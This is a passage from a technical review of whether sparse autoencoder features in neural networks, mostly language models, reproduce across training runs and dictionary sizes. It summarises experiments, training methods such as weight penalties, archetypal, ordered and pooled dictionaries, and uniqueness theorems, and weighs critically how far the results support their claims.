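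Within the TopK dictionary too, atoms that were active more often matched their partners more closely. The mean cosine was 0.96 for the most frequent atoms and 0.51 for those active on fewer than 2.4 tokens per million. Closely matched atoms also tended to have similar meanings. Song and colleagues had a language model rate the similarity of matched atoms' explanations from 1 to 10. The average was 8.3 for pairs with cosines above 0.58 and 4.1 for those between 0.34 and 0.58.

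Their experiments with artificial data compare stability with accuracy. With 16 true features in eight dimensions, three of them active at a time, TopK SAEs of the right size recovered the features with a mean cosine of 0.97 and agreed with each other about equally well. Other sizes gave different results:

| True features | Atoms | Mean cosine with true features | Mean cosine between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
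| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

An SAE with too many atoms has several candidates for the same true feature, and different runs keep different ones. Low agreement between runs can therefore understate how well each run recovers the true features. Runs can also agree because they share an error. For example, every run may merge "dog" and "labrador" in the same way if merging them lowers the penalty.

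Song and colleagues use Hillar and Sommer's theorem on specially constructed codes to explain TopK's success. For 16 atoms with three active at a time, that construction needs 940,800 data points, whereas the experiment used 50,000 random ones. The theorem also requires an exact fit, which real SAEs do not achieve. The theorem therefore makes the result plausible but does not guarantee it, even for the artificial data.

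### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 to estimate how reliably each atom reappears across runs. Each SAE had 16,384 atoms and K = 64, and was trained on the same billion tokens in the same order. For each atom in one run, they calculated the fraction of the other 95 runs that contained an atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. With that many runs, the standard error of this reappearance rate is at most about 0.05.

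The mean rate was about 0.75. This is also the share of atoms that an average pair of runs has in common under the best-match rule, so we can compare it with the earlier results:

| Study | Activations | Atoms | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, MLP | about 131,000 | Atom and encoder both match | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, MLP | 32,768 | Atom and encoder both match | 42% |
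| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | Atom has a match | 75% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, residual stream | 16,384 | Mean one-to-one cosine | 0.80 |

About half of the atoms reappeared in at least 95% of the runs. Hardly any would have done so if every atom had the same 75% chance of reappearing. Gerasimov and colleagues call atoms that reappear this often stable, and those that reappear in at most 5% of runs unstable. One of their tables gives 52% stable and 10% unstable atoms for this configuration, while another gives 45% and 8%. Many of the remaining atoms reappear in 90% to 95% of runs, so only a few have rates near the middle of the range.

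The choice of matching rule hardly affected these results, since the two rules produced sets of matched atoms that overlapped by 98%. A higher threshold necessarily reduced the share of stable atoms and increased the share of unstable ones. More training reduced the unstable share at first, but it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens, so unfinished training is unlikely to be the main cause of the instability.

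### What the unstable atoms respond to

Stable atoms were active on 0.44% of tokens on average, against 0.18% for unstable ones. To test how much each kind mattered, Gerasimov and colleagues set the codes of randomly chosen atoms to zero, removing four unstable atoms for every stable one, which more than makes up for the difference in frequency. Removing the stable atoms still damaged the reconstruction considerably, while removing the unstable ones changed it only slightly. When they put these reconstructions back into GPT-2, losing stable atoms also harmed next-token prediction much more.

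The explanations that a language model wrote for the two kinds of atom were also different. Typical unstable atoms responded to words beginning with "Tor" or containing "cran". Typical stable atoms responded to phrases such as "so as to", to reflexive pronouns, or to words about peace and calmness. Among explanations that predicted activity reasonably well, certain words were much more common for one kind:

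| Word in the explanation | Unstable atoms | Stable atoms |
|---|---|---|
| "substring" | 38.9% | 11.3% |
| "starting" | 27.6% | 5.2% |
| "phrase" | 4.1% | 32.0% |

After seeing 100 atom explanations labelled stable or unstable, GPT-5 classified another 100 with 88% accuracy. But an explanation can't replace a second training run, because atoms from SAEs trained on a randomly initialised GPT-2 also received plausible explanations, although few of these atoms were stable.

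Lim and colleagues predicted stability from the SAE itself. On Pythia-70M, their best single predictor was the average cosine between an atom and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Given one stable and one unstable atom, it ranked the stable one higher 82% of the time. Adding five other statistics, such as the average amount when active, raised this to 87%. Atoms in crowded regions were more stable than isolated ones. Lim and colleagues had expected the reverse, because crowded regions seemed to leave more freedom to rotate the atoms.

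### Same subspace, different basis

Unstable atoms may differ between runs because each run chooses different directions in the same subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues looked for such a subspace by measuring the effective rank of each group of atoms. For atoms with singular values σₖ, it is

exp(−Σₖ pₖ log pₖ), with pₖ = σₖ/(σ₁ + σ₂ + …).

The effective rank equals the number of dimensions if the atoms spread evenly over them, and is smaller if a few directions dominate. With equal numbers of atoms from each group, the effective rank was 0.65 of the full 768 dimensions for unstable atoms and 0.81 for stable ones. With a stricter cutoff of 1%, the figure for unstable atoms was 0.59. The unstable atoms thus occupy fewer dimensions than the stable ones, but with an effective rank of about 450 to 500, they are far from confined to a small subspace.

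The next test asked whether the subspace is the same in every run. Let X be the matrix of unstable atoms in one run, and let P project onto the r leading singular directions of the unstable atoms in another. The fraction of X that lies in the other run's subspace is

‖PX‖²/‖X‖².

This was close to the value for a subspace computed from X itself. However, Gerasimov and colleagues describe no random baseline for this test on GPT-2. A random subspace with 500 of the 768 dimensions would contain 65% of the squared length of randomly directed atoms. All the atoms also describe the same activations, so they might share their leading directions even if they are unstable.

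A linear classifier trained on one run to recognise unstable atoms by their direction worked almost as well on other runs. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unstable atoms it finds with the share of atoms it labels unstable that are in fact unstable, was about 0.7. Unstable atoms therefore tend to lie in the same regions from run to run, though the classifier makes many mistakes.

Gerasimov and colleagues used an artificial example to show how a shared subspace can produce unstable atoms. They placed 100 true features in 32 dimensions, eighty with generic directions and twenty in a single plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features. The SAEs recovered the generic features almost perfectly in every run, but the atoms for the features in the plane had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25. When twenty directions lie in a plane, neighbouring directions are on average only 18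 degrees apart, and the sum of two directions can be close to a multiple of a third. The plane was much more reproducible than the atoms in it.

But the data still contained information about the twenty features. Gerasimov and colleagues selected data points on which only one unstable atom was active and subtracted the contributions of the stable atoms. Each remainder should be close to a single true feature from the plane. They grouped the remainders into twenty clusters and used the cluster centres as atoms, which brought the dictionary much closer to the true features. The method requires knowing how many features to look for, so it is not yet practical for a language model. The result still shows that atoms can be unstable even when the data largely determine the true features.

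For GPT-2, the evidence suggests that many unstable atoms describe structure that other runs also represent, so researchers should be wary of treating one such atom as a unit of the network's computation. But Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that this explains every unstable atom. A shared subspace also doesn't mean that all its bases are equally good, since a change of basis usually changes how sparse the codes are. One could test this by replacing the unstable atoms of one run with those of another, refitting the codes and comparing the errors.

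For stable atoms, the matches appear to be the same features, rather than different directions that happen to be close in a crowded subspace. The correlations measured by Lim and colleagues show that the matched atoms were active on the same tokens, while the second-closest atoms were not. Agreement was even slightly higher in the most crowded regions.

### A network that solves physical equations

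Patil, Eshwar R A and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, found much lower stability in networks that learn to solve a differential equation, such as the one for heat flow. These networks learn by reducing the amount by which their output violates the equation. Patil et al. trained three networks for each of six problems, then three SAEs, each with 512 atoms, on the last hidden layer of each network.

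One-to-one matched atoms from different SAEs had a mean cosine of 0.35, and only 1.5% of the atoms exceeded 0.7. If an atom were compared with 512 random atoms in the layer's 128 dimensions, the closest would have a cosine of about 0.26. These SAEs used ReLU and an L1 penalty, so that design does not guarantee stability. Their codes were also hardly sparse, averaging 77 to 141 active atoms. Even with a known random dictionary in 128 dimensions, a code is guaranteed to be the unique sparsest one only if it has at most 64 active atoms.

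Patil and colleagues nevertheless report that the causal localisation of the features is stable. To measure localisation, they choose the atom that best tracks a physical quantity, such as the temperature gradient, and subtract its contribution from the hidden layer. They then find the smallest part of the space–time domain that contains 80% of the change in the output. Across all six problems, this part averaged 32% of the domain for SAE atoms and 59% for PCA components.

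Patil and colleagues base their claim of stability on a comparison of different physics networks, not different SAEs trained on the same network. For each network, they chose the atoms from only the first of its three SAEs. The comparison therefore does not show what they conclude, that the effect is independent of which SAE found the atoms. They also write that the standard deviation across networks was below 0.05 for four of the six problems, but the table they cite lists spreads of 0.11 to 0.33. These spreads may include differences between physical quantities as well as between networks, in which case the table cannot confirm the reported standard deviations.

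Their control experiment is also hard to interpret. They compared each chosen atom with ten others of similar average activity, and defined a negative difference to mean that the chosen atom's effect was more concentrated. By that definition, the chosen atom's effect was less concentrated in four of the six problems, yet they count the positive differences as successes. Every network already has two further SAEs, so repeating the intervention with those would test whether the localisation holds with a different dictionary.

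## Changes to training that make features more reproducible

Several research groups have changed how they train SAEs so that repeated runs produce the same features more often. Like the penalties on topic models, each change favours some dictionaries over others that fit the data about as well. But agreement between runs is easy to achieve and does not by itself make the features better.

### Agreement without learning

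Suppose two true features point at 0 and 90 degrees, and each data point contains only one of them. An analyst fixes two atoms at −30 and 120 degrees before training and learns only the encoder. Every run then has the same atoms, so the mean cosine between runs is 1. With K = 2, the reconstructions can also be exact and the codes identical across runs. For example, the data point (1, 0) has the code (1.73, 1). The dictionary passes every test of reproducibility even though each atom is 30 degrees away from the nearest true feature.

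With K = 1, the mistake shows up in the reconstruction error, because each reconstruction loses a quarter of the data point's squared length, whereas the true atoms would fit exactly. Researchers therefore have to judge stability together with reconstruction at a given sparsity. Even that check fails at K = 2, so they also need to test what the features are useful for.

### Penalising the weights

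*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* adds the term

λ(‖E‖² + ‖W‖²)

to the SAE objective, where E is the encoder's matrix. When every atom has unit length, ‖W‖² is constant and only the encoder term matters. An atom then has to reduce the error enough to justify its encoder weights, and in TopK SAEs most atoms die. The penalty thus reduces the ambiguity from spare atoms that Song and colleagues found in artificial data.

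The test used TopK SAEs with 16,384 atoms on Pythia-70M, with three seeds. Among live atoms, the share that matched across runs in both encoder and dictionary rose from under 2% to about 35%. But only 1,699 atoms were still alive at K = 40, so the number of shared features grew much less than the percentages suggest, from at most about 330 to about 600. The paper tentatively attributes most of the benefit to finding a suitable dictionary size, but it does not compare the result with an unregularised SAE of that size.

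The baseline was also unusually unstable. Without the penalty, fewer than 10% of atoms had a counterpart with cosine similarity above 0.7, whereas Lim and colleagues matched 64% in ordinary TopK SAEs half as large on the same model. Part of the penalty's benefit may therefore come from fixing a weakness of this one training recipe.

A second test added single atoms to the activations while the model wrote text, and a language model judged whether the text moved towards the atom's explained meaning. Among atoms with a valid explanation, the success rate was 6.3% for the ordinary SAE and 13.0% for the regularised SAE. All 300 sampled atoms from the ordinary SAE had a valid explanation, but only 185 of 300 from the regularised SAE did. If we count the unexplained atoms as failures, the regularised rate falls to 8.0%.

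### Atoms built from data points

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, require every atom to be a weighted average of data points:

W = XB, where B has no negative entries and its columns sum to one.

With hundreds of millions of activations, B would be far too large to learn. Fel and colleagues therefore group the activations into 32,000 clusters and use the cluster centres C instead. They also allow a small deviation Λ, whose size a constant δ limits:

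W = CB + Λ.

In the example with features at 0 and 90 degrees, this rule without Λ excludes the atoms at −30 and 120 degrees, because no average of the data points (1, 0) and (0, 1) has those directions. But it also excludes both true atoms if the only data points are (2, 1) and (1, 2), because every average of these contains at least a third of each feature. The rule depends on having data points that contain only one feature, as separability does in NMF.

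Fel and colleagues compared four runs of each method on activations from DINOv2, a vision network:

| Method | Mean matched cosine | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with L1 penalty | 0.710 | 83.9% |
| TopK SAE | 0.542 | 89.5% |
| Semi-NMF | 0.925 | 67.4% |
| Archetypal SAE, with Λ | 0.927 | 89.3% |

The archetypal SAE was as stable as semi-NMF and reconstructed almost as well as TopK. But its atoms were more crowded, which makes close matches easier to find by chance. The reported stable rank implies that a single direction accounts for about a sixth of the atoms' total squared length, compared with less than 1% for TopK.

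The stability may come from how the atoms are initialised rather than from the constraint. Fel and colleagues standardise the activations, which normally gives every coordinate a mean of zero. The cluster centres, weighted by cluster size, then average to the origin, so the origin lies inside their convex hull. If the centres span the whole space, a short enough vector in any direction also lies inside the hull. The constraint then limits an atom's length but not its direction. In the published pseudocode, each atom starts at one of the centres, so runs that share centres begin with the same dictionary. Recomputing the centres with a new seed for every run would show how much this shared starting point contributes to the stability.

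Other evidence suggests that the atoms are better as well as more stable. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects and trained SAEs with one atom for each kind of object. They measured how accurately the best single atom detected whether an object was present. On DINOv2, the archetypal SAE without Λ scored 95% and TopK scored 81%. Always answering "absent" would score between 56% and 80%, depending on the number of kinds of object, so TopK had learned rather little.

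The method may not transfer easily to language models. Gerasimov and colleagues tried it on text activations and could not obtain competitive reconstructions.

### Ordered dictionaries

Another approach gives the atoms a fixed order. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, minimise

Σₗ pₗ ‖X − W₁:ₗ H₁:ₗ‖²,

where W₁:ₗ contains the first l atoms, H₁:ₗ contains their codes, and the weights pₗ are positive. The first few atoms must therefore reconstruct the data as well as they can without the rest. Matryoshka SAEs, an earlier design, do the same for only a handful of values of l, so atoms within a group can still trade places.

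For a dictionary of orthogonal atoms with no sparsity constraint, this objective removes the rotational ambiguity, because rotating the atoms leaves the total error unchanged but changes the error when only the first l atoms are used. Rippel and colleagues showed in 2014 that the best solution is then the principal components in order.

The gain is smaller for overcomplete dictionaries. Wang and colleagues state a theorem that if the true dictionary has a spark above 2K and the codes are non-negative, the best solution consists of the true atoms, ordered from most to least frequent. But the proof takes the uniqueness of the atoms from earlier results on dictionary learning, so the theorem newly resolves only their order, which is a trivial ambiguity.

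A small example also contradicts the theorem. Suppose 60 data points contain feature A with magnitude 1, and 40 contain feature B with magnitude 2, with the two directions orthogonal. When the SAE uses both atoms, it fits the data exactly in either order. With only the first atom, the squared error is 160 if that atom is A and 60 if it is B. The objective is therefore lower with B first, although B is rarer.

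In an artificial test with 100 features in 80 dimensions, ordering did improve the atoms:

| SAE | Cosine between runs | Cosine with true features | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.026 |
| Ordered | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.007 |

The TopK runs resembled each other more than they resembled the true features, so they must have shared some errors. In a second artificial test, modelled on the one by Song and colleagues, the ordered SAE was only about as consistent as the others and had a higher error.

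On Gemma-2-2B, Wang and colleagues trained nine ordered SAEs with 4,096 atoms each. The positions of matched atoms had a rank correlation of almost 0.8 between runs. The early atoms were more stable than those of Matryoshka SAEs, but the late atoms and the dictionary as a whole were less stable.

In a further experiment on Pythia-70M, pairs of ordered SAEs started from the same seed but were trained on different text collections. Their atoms had a mean cosine similarity of about 0.8 and almost exactly the same order. Wang and colleagues suspect that the late atoms had barely moved from their shared starting point, which would mean that their similarity came from initialisation rather than training.

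### Pooling several runs

The choice of sparsity rule already affects stability. These results from Gerasimov and colleagues are for GPT-2, with the same cutoffs for stable and unstable atoms as before:

| SAE | Active atoms per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 50% | 12% |
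| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60% | 4% |

JumpReLU learns a threshold for each atom and sets activity below it to zero. The L1 penalty gives the most stable atoms and the worst reconstruction. The stability makes sense because L1 distinguishes between exact fits that TopK treats as equal. Gerasimov and colleagues also tried giving more weight to errors in directions where the activations vary little, which made the atoms more stable but the reconstruction considerably worse.

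Pooling avoids much of this trade-off by combining runs after training. Gerasimov and colleagues collect the atoms of several SAEs and discard any that has a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with one already in the pool. They keep the 16,384 atoms that reappear most often across runs, then train the new dictionary briefly on about 2 million tokens.

The pooled SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable atoms. An SAE built from the least frequent atoms did worse than one given the same brief training from random weights. During the brief training, however, some of the selected atoms became less reproducible, which suggests that unstable directions help with reconstruction.

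Pooling requires training several SAEs instead of one, although a pool built from four already consists mostly of atoms that reappear often. It cannot remove errors that the runs share, such as a merged atom for "dog" and "labrador". Because the method selects atoms by the same measure it reports, a fairer test would build two pools from separate sets of seeds and compare them.

### A stable dictionary with unstable codes

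These methods aim at stable atoms, but the theorem by Nelson and colleagues concerns the codes. For K = 2, its proof puts four atoms in a plane:

(1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89).

The first two atoms can reproduce every point in the plane, and so can the last two. The data point (1, 1) has the code (1, 1) on the first pair and (0.75, 0.75) on the second. Two runs could therefore learn the same four atoms, reconstruct every input equally well and never use the same atom. Some points, such as (1, 0), need a negative coefficient on the second pair, which the theorem allows. For larger K, the construction adds more atoms but keeps them all in a K-dimensional space.

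The theorem shows that such dictionaries exist but not that training produces them, so it does not support the paper's stronger claim that different runs are likely to learn different dictionaries and codes.

### The approximate isometry penalty

To exclude such dictionaries, the atoms that compete to explain an input should be close to orthogonal. Nelson and colleagues therefore penalise departures from restricted isometry in the combinations that occur in the data. They take two random inputs and let S be the set of atoms active on either. With G = WₛᵀWₛ, the matrix of inner products between those atoms, the penalty is

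R(S) = (1/|S|) Σᵢ (λᵢ − 1)² = tr(G²)/|S| − 1,

where |S| is the number of atoms in S and the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of G. For atoms of unit length, this is the sum of an atom's squared cosines with the others in S, averaged over S. It is zero for orthogonal atoms and 1.32 for the four atoms above.

Computing G for every pair of inputs would take too long, so Nelson and colleagues use the 2K atoms that respond most strongly to one input before TopK removes any. These tend to include the atoms most easily confused with the active ones. If g is a vector of independent standard Gaussian entries, the average of ‖Gg‖² is tr(G²), and a single draw per input gives a good enough estimate. The penalty has a weight of 0.1 in all their experiments.

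They make two other changes. Signed TopK keeps the K largest amounts in absolute value and allows them to be negative, so one atom can represent both directions. A multistep encoder starts from h = 0 and repeats

h ← TopK(Mh + E(x − b))

five times, using signed TopK and a learned matrix M. Each repetition can correct for atoms that responded only because they overlap with an active one.

### When two runs must agree

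Nelson and colleagues then prove that two SAEs have nearly the same atoms and codes, up to order and sign, if both meet six conditions:

- On every observed set S, the eigenvalues of G lie between 1 − δ and 1 + δ, with δ below 1.
- For every atom, two inputs share that atom and no other. For every pair of atoms, two inputs with no atoms in common contain one each.
- The reconstruction error is at most ε on every input.
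- For each set of K atoms that occurs, the amounts vary enough to fill some region of K-dimensional space.
- The inputs have bounded length.
- The amounts are the best possible ones for the atoms in use.

The fourth condition corrects an original version that was too weak. Nelson and colleagues found the error after the paper's acceptance, when they checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics.

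The theorem needs no true dictionary, which makes it easier to apply than the classical results, but it does not show that the two SAEs are right. It also requires very small errors:

ε ≤ ζ(1 − δ)α / (8√K(α + 2)), with α = √(1 − (2δ/(1 + δ))²).

The constant ζ measures how varied the amounts are. In the experiments, the inputs have length 1 and K is 40. Even if the active atoms are orthogonal and ζ has its largest possible value, 1, the theorem requires an error below 0.007. The best SAE on Pythia-160M had a typical error of about 0.38. The theorem can therefore suggest what might help, but it doesn't provide a guarantee for a real SAE.

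### Artificial data and real activations

The artificial data had 768 dimensions and 4,096 true atoms, of which 40 were active at a time. The atoms were either independent random directions or a mixture of clusters. In the tables, code overlap is the number of atoms active in both runs divided by the number active in either. The first overlap column uses codes from the SAE's encoder, and the second uses codes from orthogonal matching pursuit on the same dictionary.

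| Artificial data | Error | R | Overlap, encoder | Overlap, pursuit | Cosine between dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent: TopK | 0.447 | 0.098 | 0.113 | 0.172 | 0.606 |
| Signed TopK | 0.318 | 0.106 | 0.487 | 0.914 | 0.935 |
| Signed, penalty | 0.318 | 0.101 | 0.487 | 0.913 | 0.933 |
| Signed, penalty, multistep | 0.001 | 0.102 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Mixture: TopK | 0.357 | 0.120 | 0.149 | 0.250 | 0.633 |
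| Signed TopK | 0.303 | 0.229 | 0.393 | 0.675 | 0.804 |
| Signed, penalty | 0.319 | 0.095 | 0.497 | 0.706 | 0.843 |
| Signed, penalty, multistep | 0.040 | 0.230 | 0.873 | 0.877 | 0.932 |

On independent data, the cosine rises from 0.606 to 0.999, but the penalty has no visible effect. Eighty random directions in 768 dimensions already have an expected R of about 0.103, so the penalty had little left to improve. Most of the gain comes from signed codes, which the data favour by design. The true coefficients are negative half the time, so an ordinary TopK SAE would need two atoms for each true one, but it had only one.

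The multistep encoder accounts for the rest of the improvement in reproducibility. With signed TopK alone, matching pursuit found similar codes in different runs, but the simple encoder did not. This supports Plascencia's suspicion that a simple encoder can prevent an SAE from recovering known features. Nelson and colleagues report no results for a multistep encoder without the penalty, so the penalty might still help when the two are combined.

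On the mixture, the penalty raises the cosine from 0.804 to 0.843. But the most stable SAE has an R of 0.230, more than twice that of the other penalised SAE. The true atoms are probably crowded themselves, in which case a strong penalty would push the learned atoms away from them.

The results on real activations are quite different:

| Real activations | Error | R | Overlap, encoder | Overlap, pursuit | Cosine between dictionaries |
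|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M: TopK | 0.166 | 0.183 | 0.398 | 0.350 | 0.813 |
| Signed TopK | 0.177 | 0.183 | 0.631 | 0.398 | 0.873 |
| Signed, penalty | 0.179 | 0.114 | 0.526 | 0.472 | 0.858 |
| Signed, penalty, multistep | 0.148 | 0.132 | 0.375 | 0.343 | 0.797 |
| DINOv2: TopK | 0.217 | 0.163 | 0.519 | 0.320 | 0.836 |
| Signed TopK | 0.235 | 0.159 | 0.524 | 0.374 | 0.862 |
| Signed, penalty | 0.237 | 0.130 | 0.585 | 0.386 | 0.846 |
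| Signed, penalty, multistep | 0.191 | 0.137 | 0.356 | 0.305 | 0.807 |

The multistep encoder made runs on artificial data almost identical, but on both networks it gives the best reconstruction and the least stable dictionaries. On Pythia-160M, two runs with this encoder share about 22 of their 40 active atoms on a typical input, compared with 31 for signed TopK without the penalty. The penalty makes the codes found by matching pursuit more similar between runs on both networks, although the dictionaries become slightly less similar.

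Signed codes also increase the error on real activations, although they reduced it on the artificial data, so real features may be mostly one-sided. The artificial data had other advantages: every data point had an exact code with 40 atoms, the SAE had the right number of atoms, and the features occurred in random combinations. Nobody knows whether any of these conditions hold for a language model.

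Nelson and colleagues attribute the remaining instability mainly to optimisation, because the multistep encoder can reconstruct the activations well. They add that the SAEs may be too small. A third possibility is that the activations have no exact sparse code, and a more flexible encoder finds more ways to approximate them. Many dictionaries would then fit the activations almost equally well, so better optimisation would not make the runs agree.

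One could distinguish these explanations by generating data from a trained SAE's atoms and the codes it assigned to real text. If new SAEs trained on this data recovered the same atoms, then training would work with realistic codes, and the instability would come from the part of the real activations that the original SAE leaves unexplained. If they did not, the likely cause would be optimisation or a lack of variety in the codes.

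### Stability and usefulness

Nelson and colleagues call identifiability a "bare minimum" for research that looks for a network's true mechanism, since two different mechanisms cannot both be correct. This is a good reason to distrust unstable features, but not a reason to prefer the most stable dictionary. SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs, shows the difference on Pythia-160M:

| SAE | Language model's loss | Finding concepts | Removing spurious cues | Removing one concept selectively |
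|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 3.974 | 0.909 | 0.381 | 0.043 |
| Signed TopK | 4.004 | 0.906 | 0.330 | 0.031 |
| Signed, penalty | 4.003 | 0.907 | 0.348 | 0.043 |
| Signed, penalty, multistep | 3.906 | 0.908 | 0.293 | 0.044 |

The loss is measured with the SAE's reconstructions in place of the activations. Lower is better for the loss, and higher is better for the rest. Signed TopK without the penalty had the most stable atoms and codes, but it came last on three of the four tests, though only narrowly on finding concepts. The pooled dictionary for GPT-2 did better. Compared with an ordinary TopK SAE, it scored higher on finding concepts (0.673 against 0.656) and its explanations predicted activity more accurately, but both its removal scores were slightly lower.

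## Whether features persist as the dictionary grows

Researchers have to choose the number of atoms before they train an SAE. A new seed changes some of the atoms an SAE learns, and a new dictionary size may change many more. If dictionaries of 4,000 and 100,000 atoms divide the same activations into different features, agreement between runs with the same dictionary size is weak evidence about the network.

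### Why the fit cannot choose a size

A larger dictionary can always fit at least as well as a smaller one, because the extra atoms can stay inactive. An analyst might still hope that the error would stop falling once the dictionary reached the true number of features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 and found no such point. These are five of them:

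| Atoms | Active atoms per token | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

Each doubling lowered the error by between 6% and 18%.

Some of the new atoms refine old ones, which is called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found an atom for base64, a way of writing computer data with letters, digits and a few symbols. In a larger SAE, three atoms took its place: one for letters in base64, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text.

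A larger dictionary can also combine features. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six atoms, one for each colour and each shape, can describe every coloured shape using two atoms at a time. Nine atoms, one for each combination, need only one at a time. If the six directions are orthogonal and have length 1, the code for a blue square sums to 2 in the small dictionary and 1.41 in the large one. Both dictionaries fit exactly, so an L1 penalty selects the nine combinations, and the larger dictionary has no atom for "blue".

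### Moving atoms between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues test what the extra atoms do by taking an atom from a larger SAE, along with the encoder weights that compute its code, and adding its contribution to a smaller SAE's reconstruction. They call this stitching. If the error falls, the atom carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information and the stitched reconstruction counts it twice.

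Cosine similarity serves as a shortcut because testing every combination of atoms would take too long. On GPT-2, an atom of the larger SAE counts as novel if its cosine similarity with every atom of the smaller SAE is below 0.7. For two SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a lower threshold of 0.4 was chosen after examining how cosine similarity related to the change in error. Atoms above the threshold replace their counterparts in the smaller SAE instead of being added alongside them.

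Of the 1,536 atoms in the second-smallest SAE, 657 were novel compared with the smallest. One responds to the phrase "make sure", and its cosine similarity with the closest atom in the smaller SAE is about 0.3. Adding all 657 to the smaller SAE lowered its error by almost 10%, which closed a little over half the gap in error between the two. A change of seed cannot explain most of this novelty, because 94% of atoms had a match when two SAEs of the same size were trained with different seeds. The other 879 atoms have counterparts in the smaller SAE, but it has only 768 atoms, so some must share a counterpart, as they would after splitting.

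### Decomposing the atoms

Leask and colleagues then asked whether the atoms of a large SAE are combinations of simpler ones. They trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 atoms of the first. The meta-SAE had 2,304 atoms and used about four of them to represent each atom of the first SAE. An atom for Albert Einstein, for example, decomposed into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E.

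The parts resembled the atoms of a small SAE trained directly on GPT-2. When Leask and colleagues replaced each part with the most similar of those atoms and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. Given the explanations of an atom's parts, a language model picked the atom's own explanation from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance of the atoms. By a rough calculation, the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain about 5%, so the atoms share directions. But the remaining 45% could include a direction specific to Einstein. The multiple-choice test cannot rule this out. Its wrong options described random atoms, so "scientist" and "Germany" would point to Einstein even if he also had a direction of his own.

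Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). They conclude that small SAEs are incomplete, large ones are not atomic, and no single size gives canonical units. They are unsure whether such units exist, and advise researchers to try several sizes and keep the one that suits the task. Their evidence comes from two language models and does not include very large SAEs.

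### One atom for every ray

Dorrell proves that under an L1 penalty splitting can continue until the data run out. Suppose a data point uses two atoms of length 1, so that x − b = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂. By the triangle inequality,

‖x − b‖ ≤ h₁ + h₂,

with equality only if the atoms have the same direction. A single atom pointing along x − b would give the same reconstruction with a code of ‖x − b‖, which is smaller. If the dictionary has room for that atom, the two-atom code cannot be the best one. In a wide enough dictionary, therefore, the best solution uses at most one atom per data point.

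Data points on the same ray from b can share an atom, so the number of rays determines how many atoms the best solution needs. As λ approaches zero, b moves to the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data. With a larger λ, data points within λ of b need no atom. More generally, another atom can lower the loss only if the reconstruction of some data point is off by more than λ. Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 atoms on points arranged in a cross, and the solution used four of them, one for each arm.

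Activations rarely fall on so few rays. If the strengths of "blue" and "square" vary independently, nearly every blue square lies on its own ray, even though two atoms could describe them all. Leask and colleagues trained on 300 million tokens, about 3,000 for every atom in their largest dictionary, so real SAEs are far from the limit. The result also ignores the encoder, which may not be able to activate the right atom for each token. It still shows that minimising the L1 objective does not limit the dictionary to the true number of features, unless the penalty strength λ is large enough to leave some features out.

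### When the efficient dictionary is unique

Peng and colleagues assume that every activation vector x in the network equals Wh exactly, where W has M atoms of length 1 and h is non-negative with at most K non-zero entries. They also assume that W satisfies the lower bound in the restricted isometry property for vectors with at most 2K non-zero entries.

The classical uniqueness theorems compare the true dictionary only with rivals of the same size and sparsity. Peng and colleagues allow the rival to have m atoms and use up to k of them per input, provided that it also satisfies the postulate's conditions:

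| Atoms in the rival | Active atoms in the rival | Exact fit |
|---|---|---|
| Any number | Fewer than K | Impossible |
| Fewer than M | K to 2K − 1 | Impossible |
| M | K | Only with the true atoms |
| Any other case | | Not excluded |

A dictionary even one atom smaller than the true one must therefore sometimes use twice as many atoms. For each true atom, Peng and colleagues list the rival atoms needed to build it. If each true atom could be paired with a different rival atom from its list, the rival dictionary would have at least M atoms. When this is impossible, they show that some group of at most K true atoms needs at least 2K rival atoms, and at least one input mixture uses all of these.

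The theorem's richness condition requires that, for every set of K atoms, the amounts vary so much that no finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces contains them all. With K = 2, every pair of atoms must occur together in infinitely many proportions. The coloured shapes do not meet this condition, because no shape is both blue and red, and every blue square contains blue and square in equal amounts. This is why nine atoms could describe the shapes with one active atom each.

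No finite data set meets the condition either, so the theorem does not contradict Dorrell's limit. The table also leaves open the case of a dictionary with more than M atoms and K of them active, so an analyst who chooses a dictionary larger than the true size has no guarantee.

### What an undersized dictionary recovers

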